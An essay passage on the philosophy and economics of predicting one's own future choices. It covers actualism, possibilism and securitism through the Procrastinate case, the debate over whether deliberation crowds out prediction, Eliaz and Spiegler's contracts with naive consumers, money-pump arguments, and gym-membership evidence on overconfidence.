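He can act in a way that leaves no obligation unmet, even though his obligations to decline and to accept and write the review seem to conflict. If he accepted and wrote the review, it would be false that he would accept and not write it, so he would have had no obligation to decline. The drawback of this answer is that he ought to accept and write but has no obligation to accept, whereas most people assume that anyone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them.

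### What he could do

*Possibilists* keep that assumption. They hold that Procrastinate ought to do whatever belongs to the best course of action he could follow over the rest of his life. He could accept and write the review, so he ought to accept. He won't write it, but possibilists consider that his own fault and irrelevant to whether he ought to accept.

The problem with possibilism is that someone who takes the first step it requires can bring about the worst outcome. In *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, Cohen and Timmerman describe Alice, whose former partner has invited her to his wedding. Going and staying sober would be worth 20, going and getting drunk would be worth −20, and declining and spending the evening on her research would be worth 15. By the usual expected-value formula, she should accept only if her credence that she will stay sober is above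 0.875.

In a worse version, if Alice drinks she will drive home and kill three pedestrians. If that lowers the bad outcome to −2,000, the threshold rises to about 0.998. For a possibilist, neither threshold affects whether Alice ought to accept. She ought to go as long as she is able to stay sober, even if it is nearly certain that she will drink.

In effect, possibilists set w to 1 whenever the agent could follow through. Unlike the naive addict, who thinks that she will stop, a possibilist can be quite sure that Procrastinate won't write a word and still deny that this affects his obligation. Possibilists can also take some kinds of uncertainty into account. Michael Zimmerman, who defends possibilism, has a version that uses the expected value of the acts a person can intentionally perform. Presumably this version would count the chance that the review will get lost in the post, but not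 the chance that Procrastinate will never start it.

Possibilists can still give the prediction a role. They say that Procrastinate has an unconditional obligation to accept, and also a conditional one: *given that he won't write the review*, he ought to decline. The conditional obligation and the fact that he won't write the review don't together imply that he ought simply to decline. Vessel (2015), in *Against Securitism, the New Breed of Actualism in Consequentialist Thought*, notes that this would follow only if he were unable to make the condition false, and he can make it false by writing the review. Vessel also cites Zimmerman's argument that if such inferences were valid, acting morally would be "ridiculously easy".

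A friend who knows Procrastinate would surely tell him to decline. Fred Feldman, another possibilist, agrees, but thinks this can be good advice without being true. If a child always does the opposite of what we say, and hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, we shouldn't tell him to turn right. That seems a fair account of the friend's advice, but it is less helpful to Procrastinate when he is deciding alone, because he can hardly give himself false advice and believe it.

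Possibilism looks least plausible where nobody else is involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example from Christopher Woodard in which Smith, who is afraid of flying, would benefit from a trip but would not board the plane if she bought a ticket. Woodard finds it hard to believe that the fact that she wouldn't board is irrelevant to whether she should buy one. Zimmerman replies that Smith can control whether she boards, and that this is what matters. Defenders of resolute choice would have some sympathy with him. Still, if Smith follows his advice, she will pay for a flight she doesn't take. Possibilism may be right about what Smith and Procrastinate could be criticised for, but that doesn't settle whether Smith should buy the ticket or how Procrastinate should answer the editor.

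### What he can secure now

Another case of Portmore's, adapted from Jacob Ross, shows that actualists sometimes hold too much fixed. Alice (a different Alice) is about to give her rival Betty a glass of arsenic. If she gave Betty drain cleaner instead, Betty would survive with a badly damaged throat. Giving drain cleaner is better than not giving it, because Alice would otherwise use the arsenic, so it seems she ought to give Betty drain cleaner. This is absurd, because she could just as easily give her water. Jackson and Pargetter could add that Alice ought to choose water when we compare all the drinks, but on their view she would still be obliged to give Betty drain cleaner.

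*Securitists* avoid this by holding fixed only what the agent's present intentions can't change. Whether Alice reaches for the arsenic depends on what she intends now, so it doesn't excuse her, and she ought to give Betty water. If Procrastinate would fail to write the review whatever he intended today, he ought to decline. But suppose he would write it if he sincerely decided today to do so, and would fail only because he would accept while already intending not to write it. Then he can secure the review, and he ought to accept.

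These theories usually assume that we know what Procrastinate would do, but we can restate them with probabilities. A simple actualist uses the chance that Procrastinate will write the review given the intentions he will actually have when he accepts. A securitist uses the highest chance Procrastinate could give himself by what he intends now, and a possibilist uses 1.

| Chance of writing with his actual intentions | Chance with the best intentions he can form now | Actualist | Securitist | Possibilist |
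|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | Decline | Decline | Accept |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | Decline | Accept | Accept |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | Accept | Accept | Accept |

In the middle row, Procrastinate would accept half-heartedly, with a 0.2 chance of writing the review, although a serious decision today would raise that chance to 0.7. It would be odd for him to decline because of half-heartedness that he could drop immediately. But he does need evidence that a serious decision would raise the chance to 0.7.

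Vessel objects that securitism makes morality much more demanding for good people than for bad ones. The reliable colleague can secure the review and so has to write it, while Procrastinate, who can't, has no such obligation. The usual reply is that we already treat other people's future choices as fixed when nothing we do will change them, and that we should treat our own the same way when our present intentions can't change them. This seems reasonable as advice about whether to accept the invitation, but less convincing as a judgement on Procrastinate, since he will still be the one making the later choice.

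Vessel also asks whether Procrastinate can sincerely intend to finish a review that he knows he won't finish. This seems unlikely, for the same reason that nobody can easily intend to drink Kavka's toxin. Portmore answers that a sufficiently irrational person could do it.

Another difficulty concerns timing. In a variant that Cohen and Timmerman describe, Alice declines the wedding invitation and stays in. Nothing she decides this morning would make her do research tonight, and the best evening she can secure is playing video games, worth 5. Securitism therefore implies that, as of this morning, she ought to play video games tonight. But when the evening comes she will be able to settle down to research, worth 15, so she ought then to do that instead. Her obligation changes although she has done nothing wrong in the meantime. A securitist can say that her obligations changed because her abilities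 did. That may be right, but it is strange to have an obligation now to do something tonight if one is bound to lose the obligation before then.

Smith proposed that Procrastinate has a primary obligation to do the best he can secure and a secondary one that takes his failings as given. If he isn't going to meet the first, he should at least meet the second. This lets us criticise him and still tell him what to do about the editor.

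### Does deciding rule out predicting?

Everyone but the possibilist lets Procrastinate use a prediction of his own behaviour in deciding what he ought to do. White (2020), in *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning*, gives an example that makes this look disreputable. A friend who has come into some money says he will probably gamble it away at the racetrack. He agrees that saving it would be better, but says he is only predicting what he will do, as anyone who knows him would. White thinks the friend is speculating about his own conduct when he should be deciding it.

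Some philosophers go further and say that a rational person can't have such credences while making up their mind. Isaac Levi called this thesis *deliberation crowds out prediction*. On this view, a diner deciding between red and white wine should have no credence, not even 50%, that she will choose red. Onlookers may have one, and so may she when she isn't deciding.

Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that credences about one's own choice would have no use in making that choice. A diner choosing a wine needs to know how much she would like each one and what would follow from ordering it. Her belief that she will probably order the red is not a reason to order it, and the formula for expected utility does not include the probability that she will perform the act.

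Spohn also argued that the diner's bets could not reveal these credences. Suppose a friend offers her a bet that costs $10 and pays $100 if she orders white. She can take it, order white and make $90. If the bet costs $900 and pays $990, she can also make $90, so it should appeal to her just as much. A racegoer offered those terms on a horse would need to think the horse had more than a 10% chance of winning to take the first bet, and more than about a 91% chance to take the second. The diner doesn't care about the odds, because she can make sure that she wins.

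Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, develops this into an argument that such credences would leave her nothing to choose. Suppose she prefers red and someone offers her a bet that pays $100 if she orders it. She could pay any price up to $100 without losing money, since she can order red and collect. If her credence is the highest fraction of the prize she would pay, it is 1. She is therefore certain that she will order red, and no longer considers white a serious possibility. But a theory of rational choice is meant to rule out some of a person's options, and here it would have none left to rule out. Levi concludes that it is better to say she has no credence. He allows that she could assign a probability to her choice without contradicting herself, but calls that probability "a useless epiphenomenon" for deliberation.

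Wlodek Rabinowicz objected that the price she would pay for the bet together with the red wine is not the price she would pay for the bet alone. If she has any doubt that she will order red, she may well not want to pay $99 to win $100. Levi answers that she can't have that doubt when taking the bet and ordering red is one of her options, and that if the bet really is on its own, she isn't deciding about the wine. This looks like a stalemate, because Rabinowicz thinks people can doubt what they will do while they decide, and Levi assumes they can't.

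In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek argues against tying credences to bets. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, as he does every night. But if someone offered him a million dollars for falling asleep, he would lie awake worrying about it, so the bet would change the credence it was supposed to measure. A bet on one's own choice would likewise change one's credence about that choice.

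He also thinks that people plainly do have these credences. Suppose someone spends weeks choosing between jobs at two universities, and partway through, one university raises its salary offer by $10,000. They would naturally think themselves more likely to go there, even though they haven't decided. Defenders of the thesis sometimes claim that people who are deciding have no evidence about what they will choose. Hájek replies that they have the same evidence from their past choices that other people have, and their own inclinations as well. He follows James Joyce in holding that a person's own will provides evidence that can override any evidence an onlooker has.

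Another of Hájek's objections applies directly to Procrastinate, who has terrible evidence of being rational. In Levi's argument, a rational person is certain that they will choose rationally. Hájek thinks that a rational person should usually leave some room for doubt, because their evidence for their own rationality is never good enough to justify certainty.

Hájek seems right that a person can have a credence about what they are deciding, but whether they should use it is a separate question. Vavova's comment on his paper describes the thesis as a ban on taking predictions of one's choice into account while deliberating. Hájek reports that Huw Price has retreated to a similar position, suggesting that people may have these credences while deciding but that the credences don't guide the decision. That weaker claim fits the wine case quite well. But some theories give such credences a larger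 role. On Brian Skyrms's account, a person decides by repeatedly raising their credence that they will take the options that look better than their current mixture of options, until one option is virtually certain.

### Today's reply and next month's review

Procrastinate can avoid most of this dispute, because he is deciding how to answer the editor and predicting what he will do next month. Levi "readily" agrees that people may assign probabilities to what they will do when they aren't deliberating about it and it isn't under their control.

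Levi's account gives a reason not to describe Procrastinate's options today as "accept and write the review", "accept and don't write it" and "decline", which would make writing it part of today's choice. Levi thinks that something is an option for a person only if they should be certain that it will happen if they choose it. Procrastinate can't be certain that he will write the review if he decides to today, so "accept and write the review" isn't yet an option in Levi's sense, and he can assign a credence to it. Securitists use a similar test, based on what a person's present intentions can secure. When he sits down to write next month, writing the review will be an option, and he will have to decide whether to do it rather than predict whether he will.

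The two choices are sometimes linked. Hájek imagines someone who is deciding between pizza and Chinese food tonight and who believes that he will choose the same way next Tuesday. Any credence he has about Tuesday is then also a credence about tonight. Similarly, suppose Procrastinate is sure that he will write the review only if he starts it this afternoon, and that if he starts it he will finish it. His forecast for next month is then also a forecast about this afternoon, so he should decide about this afternoon before he makes the forecast.

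### One person with two questions

The thesis draws on an older idea, going back to Kant, that a person can look at their future from two standpoints. On this view, they predict what they will do as a spectator and decide what to do as an agent, and they can't do both at once. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, a draft on the Aristotelian Society's website, argues that philosophers should give up this picture. A tennis player can predict that she will lose a match or decide to throw it. To predict, she asks whether she will lose and looks for evidence, such as her opponent's form. To decide, she asks whether *to* lose and considers what she would gain from it. Different reasons bear on the two questions, but one person can have both in mind. She might decide to throw the match because she predicts that she would lose anyway and wants to save her strength.

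Hieronymi agrees that no prediction can take the place of a decision. If neuroscientists told someone that a chip in her brain would make her decide to go for a walk, and she believed them, she still couldn't intentionally go for a walk without deciding to. But it doesn't follow that she has to forget the prediction before she decides.

Most of Hieronymi's argument comes from what she calls happy cases, in which people predict that they will do what they think they should. Suppose a woman's closest friend is certain that the woman will adopt a child, and the woman trusts her friend and becomes certain too. She hasn't decided yet, and she doesn't yet see the reasons as clearly as her friend says she will. As she comes to see them, she doesn't need to set the prediction aside, and if anything, she will be impressed by how well her friend knows her.

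Hieronymi distinguishes a future that is uncertain from one that is still open to decision, though it can seem that the second must also be uncertain. If a person has a genetic condition with a 30% chance of becoming fatal, and nothing they do will affect that chance, the outcome is uncertain but not up to them. The adoption is certain, but it would not happen without a decision. Deciding stops making sense only when nothing a person decides can make a difference.

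So Procrastinate's mistake, if he makes one, can't just be that he relies on a prediction about himself. A whistle-blower who comes forward partly because she is confident that her resolve will hold does the same, and nobody objects. What is wrong in his case is that his evidence shows him doing one thing while his reasons favour another. Hieronymi thinks it is usually best to find a way of doing what the reasons favour, for example by making a side bet that he will finish the review. If that isn't possible, he should decline. Simply resolving harder would be irresponsible, she thinks, because other people will bear part of the cost if he fails. (Accepting is also a sort of promise, and promising against the evidence is a larger problem in marriage.)

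This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that Procrastinate declines in bad faith. He admits that the failure would be his own and declines so that it does less damage, whereas the gambler at the racetrack talks as though his prediction had left him no choice.

### Profiting from one's own weakness

Some uses of such predictions are still objectionable. White describes Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets. A friend has confided in him, and he reasons that since he will let the secret out eventually, he may as well tell it now and impress the people he is with. In another version, Pierre expects that if he waits he will blurt it out when it would do far more harm, so he reveals it now to limit the damage. He predicts in both versions that he will let the secret out, but he seems to behave badly only in the first. White thinks this is because people shouldn't use their expected wrongdoing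 to claim benefits that they would have to give up if they were better or stronger-willed. Hieronymi prefers to say that people choosing a second-best plan should still be guided by the reasons they would want to act on if they could count on themselves.

The threshold formula doesn't distinguish between the two Pierres, because it works with any utilities we put into it. White's rule restricts which utilities we may use. Declining is worth 5 because the editor will find another reviewer. If Procrastinate raises this to 7 because he would enjoy the free weekends, he is treating the same free time that would have tempted him away from the review as a reason to decline it.

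The rule is harder to defend when nobody else stands to lose. In another of White's examples, a man whose doctor has put him on a strict diet thinks he is unlikely to keep to it long enough to benefit, so he sees little point in refusing pizza at lunch. Suppose keeping to the diet is worth 10 to him, he gives himself a 5% chance of managing it, and the pizza is worth 1. Refusing the pizza then has an expected value of 0.5, so he should eat it. If White forbids him to count the pleasure of the pizza, and he gives up the diet next week, he will have missed a good lunch for nothing. But the 5% is partly a forecast about this lunch, which he is deciding now. If he refuses the pizza, he should raise his estimate a little before repeating the calculation at dinner.

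## A casino promotion that profits from misplaced confidence

If Professor Procrastinate overestimates himself and accepts, the editor is worse off too. But a seller can profit from a customer's mistake, because some customers spend far more when they are wrong about what they will want later. In *Contracting with Diversely Naive Agents*, Eliaz and Spiegler (2006) work out what such a seller would offer, starting with the example of a casino.

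A visitor wants to play a slot machine once, for the experience, and would pay up to $6. After one game he will want to keep playing, and will pay up to $5 for each of ten more. The casino's managers know this about their visitors. They offer a standard price of $6 a game, and a promotion in which the first game is free and a further ten cost $49.99.

Suppose a visitor is certain that his tastes won't change. He expects to play one game whichever deal he picks, so he takes the promotion and gets that game free. He then finds that he wants ten more, which are now worth $50 to him, and buys them for $49.99. A second visitor knows that playing one game will make him want more. He chooses the standard fare of $6 a game because he won't be willing to pay that much for another game, and so will stop after one. The promotion is cheaper per game (about $4.54 if he plays all eleven), but he prefers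 the higher price because it will keep him from playing on, just as Ulysses wanted tight ropes to hold him back.

### How sure the customer has to be

Eliaz and Spiegler give the example only for visitors who are certain one way or the other. Their paper does not include the arithmetic for visitors who are unsure, which requires an assumption about what the ten extra games are worth to a visitor when he walks in. Here, they are assumed to be worth nothing.

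Let θ be his persistence credence (the same quantity as p, but Eliaz and Spiegler use the Greek letter). The standard fare gives him a game worth $6 for $6, so its value is 0. The promotion is worth 6 to him if his tastes last. If they change, it is worth 6 − 49.99 = −43.99. He should take it when

6θ − 43.99(1 − θ) > 0

which means when θ is above 43.99/49.99, or about 0.88. In effect he is betting on his own tastes, and risking $43.99 to win $6. At a credence of 0.95 the bet is worth about $3.50 to him. At 0.8, which many people would call being reasonably sure, it costs him about $4 on average, and he should pay full price for his one game. If each extra game were worth a dollar to him now, the threshold would fall only to 0.85.

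The managers can attract less confident people by adding a gift of, say, $19 in cash, which the visitor keeps even if he leaves after the free game. The promotion is then worth 25 to him if his tastes last and −24.99 if they change, so anyone whose credence that his tastes will last is above 0.5 should take it. The casino now makes only $30.99 from each person who plays on, but far more people play on. If visitors' credences are spread evenly between 0 and 1, everyone's tastes change, and the machines cost nothing to run, the casino makes an average of $18.50 per visitor. It would make $11.28 without the cash and $6 with the standard fare alone.

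### Imaginary and real actions

The general model has two periods. In the first, the customer signs a contract that sets a price t(a) for each action a he might later choose. In the second, he chooses. His utility from the actions is u when he signs. He thinks it will still be u with probability θ and will otherwise have changed to v, while the seller is certain that it will be v. The customer values a contract at

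θ[u(x) − t(x)] + (1 − θ)[u(y) − t(y)]

where x is what he would choose if his tastes lasted and y is what he would choose if they changed. He uses u in both halves, so this is the sailor's calculation with present utilities.

Eliaz and Spiegler call x the *imaginary* action, because the seller expects it will never happen, and y the *real* action. In the casino, the imaginary action is to leave after the free game and the real one is to play eleven games. Only the real action brings in money. The seller includes the imaginary action to make the contract attractive, and can price it generously because nobody will choose it.

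A contract is *exploitative* if the customer pays more for the real action than it was worth to him when he signed. Eliaz and Spiegler prove that a single cut-off in θ separates the customers who sign such contracts from those who don't. A customer who signs one expects to lose if his tastes change, so he must expect to gain if they last. Someone with a higher θ gives that gain more weight and so likes the contract more. If a customer with a θ of 0.9 signs an exploitative contract, everyone with a higher θ will sign one too.

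All customers below the cut-off get the same contract. It commits them to the action whose value to them now most exceeds its cost to the seller, and it charges them exactly that value. They gain nothing, but they are protected if their tastes change. The seller can offer this contract without losing the overconfident customers to it, because it gives no one a net gain. Above the cut-off, higher confidence never makes a customer better off, judged by the preferences he had when he signed, and never reduces the seller's profit.

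Eliaz and Spiegler define exploitation by the earlier self's preferences. They admit that this is a choice, and show that a naive customer's later self can end up better off than a cautious customer's later self. In the casino, the changed visitor gets ten games he wants at a cent below their value to him. Few people would take his side. But they also mention a cable television company whose customers become hooked on the full set of channels once they have it. If a customer keeps enjoying the channels for years, it is less obvious that the company has cheated him.

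### A credit card that rewards self-restraint

In one of their examples, which has an unusually neat cut-off, a consumer can borrow any amount up to 1 on a credit card. When she signs up, she values the first 0.5 she spends at face value and anything beyond that at half its face value. Once she has the card, she will value all of it at face value. Each unit of credit costs the lender c, which is between 0.5 and 1, and customers' credences are again spread evenly.

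Cautious customers get a card with a prohibitive rate on anything over one half. Confident customers get a card that charges (c + 1)/4 for borrowing one half and (c + 3)/4 for borrowing the full amount. A confident customer, judging by her present utilities, gains (1 − c)/4 if she stops at one half and loses c/4 if she borrows everything. Her decision threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, which is c.

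| Lender's unit cost (c) | Gain if she borrows half | Loss if she borrows everything | Cut-off in θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.025 | 0.225 | 0.9 |

A lender whose own funds are expensive earns little from the extra borrowing and can't afford much of a reward for self-restraint, so only customers who are very confident in their self-restraint sign up. A lender with cheaper funds offers a bigger reward, which also attracts people who have more doubts about themselves.

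The cut-off exactly matches the cost because the example uses simple numbers. In another example, a card company sends clients a cheque if they try a protection plan, and lets them keep the cheque if they cancel. A client doesn't want the plan now but will want full cover once she has it. The cut-off is 0.5, so she will accept if she thinks she is more likely than not to cancel. In a version of the casino story based on players' clubs, which subsidise both small and large bets, the cut-off is 5/6.

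Eliaz and Spiegler call these examples highly stylised, and some of the real practices have other explanations. A players' club may just be a loyalty scheme, like an airline's. Choosing a higher-rate loan over a cheaper one is harder to explain, unless the borrower wants the rate to restrain them. Eliaz and Spiegler cite a 1971 survey in which 29% of borrowers deliberately chose the higher rate, but concede that nobody can tell whether these borrowers were binding themselves unless we know how they would have repaid the cheaper loan.

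### What the customer can infer from the offer

The visitor might ask why the casino's managers are giving away a $6 game. Suppose they make the offer to everyone. They lose a $6 sale whenever someone takes the free game and leaves, and they take in $49.99 whenever someone plays on, so they come out ahead only if more than 12% of the people who accept play on. But a visitor should accept only if his own chance of playing on is less than 12%. If the managers have judged correctly that the promotion is profitable, it is therefore a bad bet for the average person who accepts, and the visitor needs some reason to think he is less likely than average to play on. Having taken the free game at twenty other casinos and left each time would be some evidence of that.

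If the managers choose whom to invite, an invitation is evidence about him in particular. Say his credence that he will leave starts at 0.95 (odds of 19 to 1), and the managers invite 90% of the people who will play on but only 10% of those who will leave. The invitation divides his odds by nine, to about 2.1 to 1, so his credence falls to 0.68, from well above the threshold to well below it.

Customers in the model never reason like this. Eliaz and Spiegler offer two possible explanations: customers may not realise that the seller knows more than they do, or they may accept that the seller is right about people in general but think themselves an exception. (Evidence from gyms bears on how common such overconfidence is.) The model needs one or the other, because if the customer and the seller agree about the chance that his tastes will last, the seller's best plan is a single contract that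 exploits nobody, even though tastes change just as before. A customer who is wrong about his future tastes can lose out even if he judges each outcome by the tastes he would have then, so the seller's profit requires disagreement about the future but not inconsistent preferences.

A generous offer isn't always evidence of a trap. If the casino is trying to lure people from a rival, it isn't giving up a $6 sale, and it can profit even if very few of them play on. A free trial can also mean that the seller is confident in the product, in which case a customer who changes his mind has learned something. But Eliaz and Spiegler point out that a firm that only wanted to win customers from its rivals would have no obvious reason to attach the gift to just one of its contracts. They also consider a population in which some people's tastes do last. The seller then has to pay for some of the gifts,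 so the offers become less generous and the cut-off rises.

### Paying to swap and paying to swap back

The visitor's loss of $43.99 does not show that anything was wrong with his preferences. If he had poor evidence for his confidence, he made a mistake about himself. If he had good evidence, he was either unlucky or up against someone who knew more, like a poker player whose opponent has seen his cards.

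Still, paying to end up where you started looks irrational. Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, begins with someone who pays a nickel to swap a banana for an apple and then another nickel to swap back, leaving her with the banana she started with and ten cents less.

Whether the first swap was foolish depends on p. Suppose having the apple instead of the banana is worth 3 to her now and each swap costs 1. If her tastes last, she gains 2. If they change, she will pay another 1 to reverse the swap, and will be down 2 in all. Swapping is worth

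2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2

so she should do it when p is above 0.5. At 0.8 the swap is worth 1.2, and it would be silly to refuse just because she has one chance in five of looking ridiculous. If the apple were worth 11 more to her than the banana, she should swap at any credence above 1/6, even though she would probably be back the next day with another coin.

She can't reasonably go on like this forever, though. Suppose she starts with a credence of 0.9, as if she had seen her tastes last nine times out of ten, and adds each new change to the record. After eight changes in a row, the record is nine out of eighteen. Her credence is then 0.5 and she has no reason to swap again, so no one can keep taking her coins for long.

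### Preferences that go round in a circle

Philosophers and economists use a similar story, the *money pump*, to argue that certain preferences are irrational in themselves. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends every axiom of expected utility theory with such arguments. The usual target is a person with *cyclic* preferences, who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the exploiter is a university dean, and A, B and C are job contracts. The candidate holds A but prefers C, so she pays the dean $20 to exchange it. She pays another $20 to exchange C for B, because she prefers B to C, and a third $20 to exchange B for A, because she prefers A to B. She now holds A again but has $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades.

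She could avoid the loss in this version by looking ahead, as Wlodek Rabinowicz explains in *Money Pump with Foresight*. Suppose the dean stops making offers as soon as she refuses one. She can see that if she ever holds B, she will pay to return to A. So when she holds C and the dean offers her B, she is choosing between keeping C and paying more to end up back with A, and she keeps C. She has paid $20 once for a contract she prefers to the one she had.

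Rabinowicz then presents a money pump that works even on someone with foresight, because the exploiter is persistent. Suppose that, whatever she decides, the dean will come back three times, each time offering her the contract she prefers to the one she holds, and that her preferences are strong enough to outweigh the fees. She knows she will accept the last offer. At the second offer, accepting will therefore take her two steps round the circle, and refusing will take her one. She always prefers the contract one step further on, so she will accept. At the first offer, accepting will therefore take her three steps round, back to A, while refusing will take her two steps, to B. She prefers A to B, so she accepts, and pays $60 to end up with A.

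When considering the first offer, she has to predict what she would do at the second if she had refused the first. But by her own reasoning that refusal would have been irrational, so it is unclear why she should trust herself to be rational afterwards. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, argue that this problem doesn't arise if her reasoning leads her at every point to a choice that ends the series.

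The dean could run a series like that. First he asks for $20 to let her keep A for good. If she refuses, he offers to swap A for B, and if she refuses again, A for C. Any deal she accepts is final. She would accept the third offer because she prefers C to A. She would therefore accept the second to avoid ending up with C. So she pays $20 at the first offer to avoid ending up with B. She could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

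These pumps all depend on the assumption that her preferences stay the same from the first offer to the last. The $20 buys her protection against her own later choices, and it is worth paying only if she is likely to make them. Suppose she would give $100 to have A rather than B, but thinks there is only a 10% chance that her circle of preferences will last, and that otherwise she will settle on A and keep it. Refusing the dean's first offer then costs her $10 on average, which is less than the $20 she would pay by accepting, so she should refuse.

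The assumption also makes the argument persuasive. The person with the banana preferred apples at one time and bananas at another, and each preference made sense on its own. The job candidate has all three of her preferences at once, and whichever contract she holds, she would rather have another. The dean's profit can't come from the candidate changing her mind, so it is natural to blame the preferences themselves.

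### Losses that nobody is to blame for

In *Options and Diachronic Tragedy*, Hedden (2013) doubts that a loss spread over time can ever prove this much. One of his cases adapts Derek Parfit's story of a Russian nobleman who will inherit $100,000 at sixty. At twenty he is a fervent leftist, and he knows that by sixty he will be an equally fervent rightist. He can sign a contract now that will give $50,000 of the inheritance to left-wing causes, and at sixty he will be able to give the other $50,000 to right-wing causes. The two gifts would cancel out, and at both ages he would rather keep all the money than make both gifts.

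Suppose at twenty he thinks a gift to the left does 10 units of good, a gift to the right does 10 units of harm, and losing $50,000 does him 4 units of harm.

| | He gives to the right at sixty | He keeps the rest at sixty |
|---|---|---|
| He signs at twenty | −8 | 6 |
| He doesn't sign | −14 | 0 |

Signing is better by 6 in both columns, so he should sign however likely he thinks he is to stay on the left. The same reasoning will lead him to give to the right when he is sixty. He ends up in the top left corner, although he would have preferred the bottom right at both ages. Unlike the visitor to the casino, he foresaw the whole sequence, but he could not find a better choice at either age.

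The argument that the nobleman acted irrationally is that he ought not to make both gifts, yet at each age he ought to make the one in front of him, so his preferences make it impossible to do everything he ought. Hedden replies that "ought", in the sense that concerns rationality, applies only to a person's options, and that a person's only options at a given time are the decisions they can make then. Nobody can decide at a single moment what to do at both twenty and sixty, unless they believe that the decision will hold. The nobleman made two decisions forty years apart, and each was the best available. Hedden compares him to the two suspects in the prisoner's dilemma. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, and few people conclude that one of them must be irrational because both end up with longer sentences than if they had kept quiet.

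If the nobleman believes he can bind himself, however, he should decide at twenty to give to the left and never to the right. Signing the contract without also ruling out gifts to the right would be a mistake. If he decides to give only to the left and then abandons that decision at sixty, Hedden thinks he was wrong about his ability to bind himself but was not irrational at either age.

Hedden agrees that the job candidate's preferences are probably irrational, but he doesn't rely on the dean example to show it. If people should prefer one thing to another only when they have more reason to want it, then cyclic preferences can't all be justified, because nobody can have more reason to want A than B, B than C, and C than A. He thinks a foreseeable loss is at most a symptom of irrationality, and that rational people can face one too. Similarly, he notes that people with an inflated opinion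 of their talents tend to be happier and more successful, but that this doesn't make an accurate opinion irrational.

### Can a person be irrational without ever being irrational at a time?

Some philosophers reject Hedden's restriction to single moments. Andreou discusses Sergio Tenenbaum's view that people can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment during it. Someone might have ten years to write a novel and want throughout to have written it. On any given evening, taking a few hours off won't affect whether he finishes, so it seems reasonable. But if he takes every evening off, he won't have a novel, and it is hard to deny that he has gone wrong, even though no particular evening off was a mistake.

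This is a good objection to the claim that only single decisions can be irrational, but it works best for people whose aims last. The novelist failed by a standard he accepted the whole time, while the nobleman's only such standard was a dislike of wasting money, which was weaker at both ages than his politics.

Hedden's account of options faces another difficulty. He wants people's options to depend only on their beliefs and desires, so that they can know what their options are, and he also wants options to be things people can really do. But a demon might watch a man's brain, ready to strike him down if he is about to make any decision. The man can't make any decisions, so he has no options. Anyone else with the same beliefs and desires must then have no options either, even if no demon is watching her, and the same argument applies to everybody. Hedden replies that a person in the demon's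 power isn't subject to the demands of rationality. That seems right about the victim, but it means giving up the idea that beliefs and desires alone determine a person's options.

Doody asks why paying to swap and swap back looks so foolish if Hedden is right that rationality only ever concerns what a person does at one time. He compares two game shows. In the first, a contestant knows which of two boxes contains a skiing holiday and which contains a beach holiday. She must put a $50 voucher in one box and, moments later, pick a box to keep. She slightly prefers the beach, so she puts the voucher in that box. Then she changes her mind and takes the skiing holiday without the voucher.

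In the second show, the contestant wants a ranch holiday rather than a cruise, and a die roll has decided which box holds it. She puts the voucher in the box with a 5/6 chance of holding the ranch holiday, learns that the holiday is in the other box, and takes that box. Like the first contestant, she made a sensible bet and missed out on $50, but people tend to think the first was irrational and the second unlucky.

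Doody's explanation is that people want to look like reliable partners, and that someone whose tastes keep shifting, or who can't predict them, looks unreliable. The first contestant could have hidden her change of heart by taking the beach holiday and the voucher, but the second could not have hidden her bad luck. If the first contestant cares how her behaviour looks, as nearly everyone does, she may have acted against her own desires when she chose the skiing box. Hedden can call acting against one's desires irrational without appealing to a rule about consistency over time.

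The account is ingenious, though Doody admits that its evolutionary story is speculative. It also implies that a creature with no interest in its reputation could swap fruit back and forth all day without being irrational, which most people find hard to accept. Doody replies that our intuitions about rationality come from dealing with other social beings and may not be reliable about such creatures. That may be true, but it makes the theory difficult to test.

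People are more forgiving in an example that Doody takes from Jean-Paul Sartre. A student has to choose between fighting the Nazis and looking after his sick mother. He joins the army, completes his training, and then goes home to her after all. He would have done better to stay with her from the start, but hardly anyone would call him irrational. Doody thinks this is because so much is at stake, months have passed, and a choice like this can change who a person is. Sarah Moss observes that people object most to changes of mind that are quick, unreflective, repeated or strategic, and suggests that in such cases the person may not really have changed their mind.

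How quickly a preference changes may also be evidence about p. The game-show contestant needed a credence of only 0.5 that she would still prefer the beach, which is what Doody takes "reasonably confident" to mean in her case. But if her preference could reverse between one round and the next, she may not have had good grounds for even that credence. The student's preference lasted through months of training, and he may have had good reason to expect it to last longer.

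## Gym memberships and the accuracy of forecasts about oneself

The casino profits only if its visitors are overconfident about their tastes. Gyms are a good place to test whether people make this mistake, because many record what each member paid and how often she came.

Suppose a woman who wants to get fit can pay a gym $70 a month for as many visits as she likes, or $10 each time she goes. If her present preferences last, she will go nine times a month, and if they don't, she will go four times. Paying by the visit would then cost her $90 or $40, so with a persistence credence of p she should expect to pay

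90p + 40(1 − p) = 40 + 50p

This is more than $70 when p is above 0.6, so on cost alone she should then choose the flat fee. The threshold is very sensitive to the fee. At $60 she needs a credence of only 0.4, and at $85 she needs 0.9.

### What members paid

DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006), in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, examined the records of 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England over about three years. An employee swiped each member's card at every visit, so the attendance records were unusually accurate. Two of the clubs offered a monthly contract for $70 to $85, which renewed itself until the member cancelled, and an annual contract for the price of ten months, which expired unless the member renewed it. People could also buy a ten-visit pass for $100. Of those who signed a flat-rate contract, 89% chose the monthly one.

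Many members' employers paid part of the fee, so DellaVigna and Malmendier looked separately at 866 people who paid at least $70 a month themselves. In their first six months, these people paid an average of $75 a month and went 4.4 times a month, or just over $17 a visit. Four out of five would have saved money by using passes for the same visits. Those who joined in the first six months of the study spent an average of $1,423 on their memberships and could have saved $614 of that.

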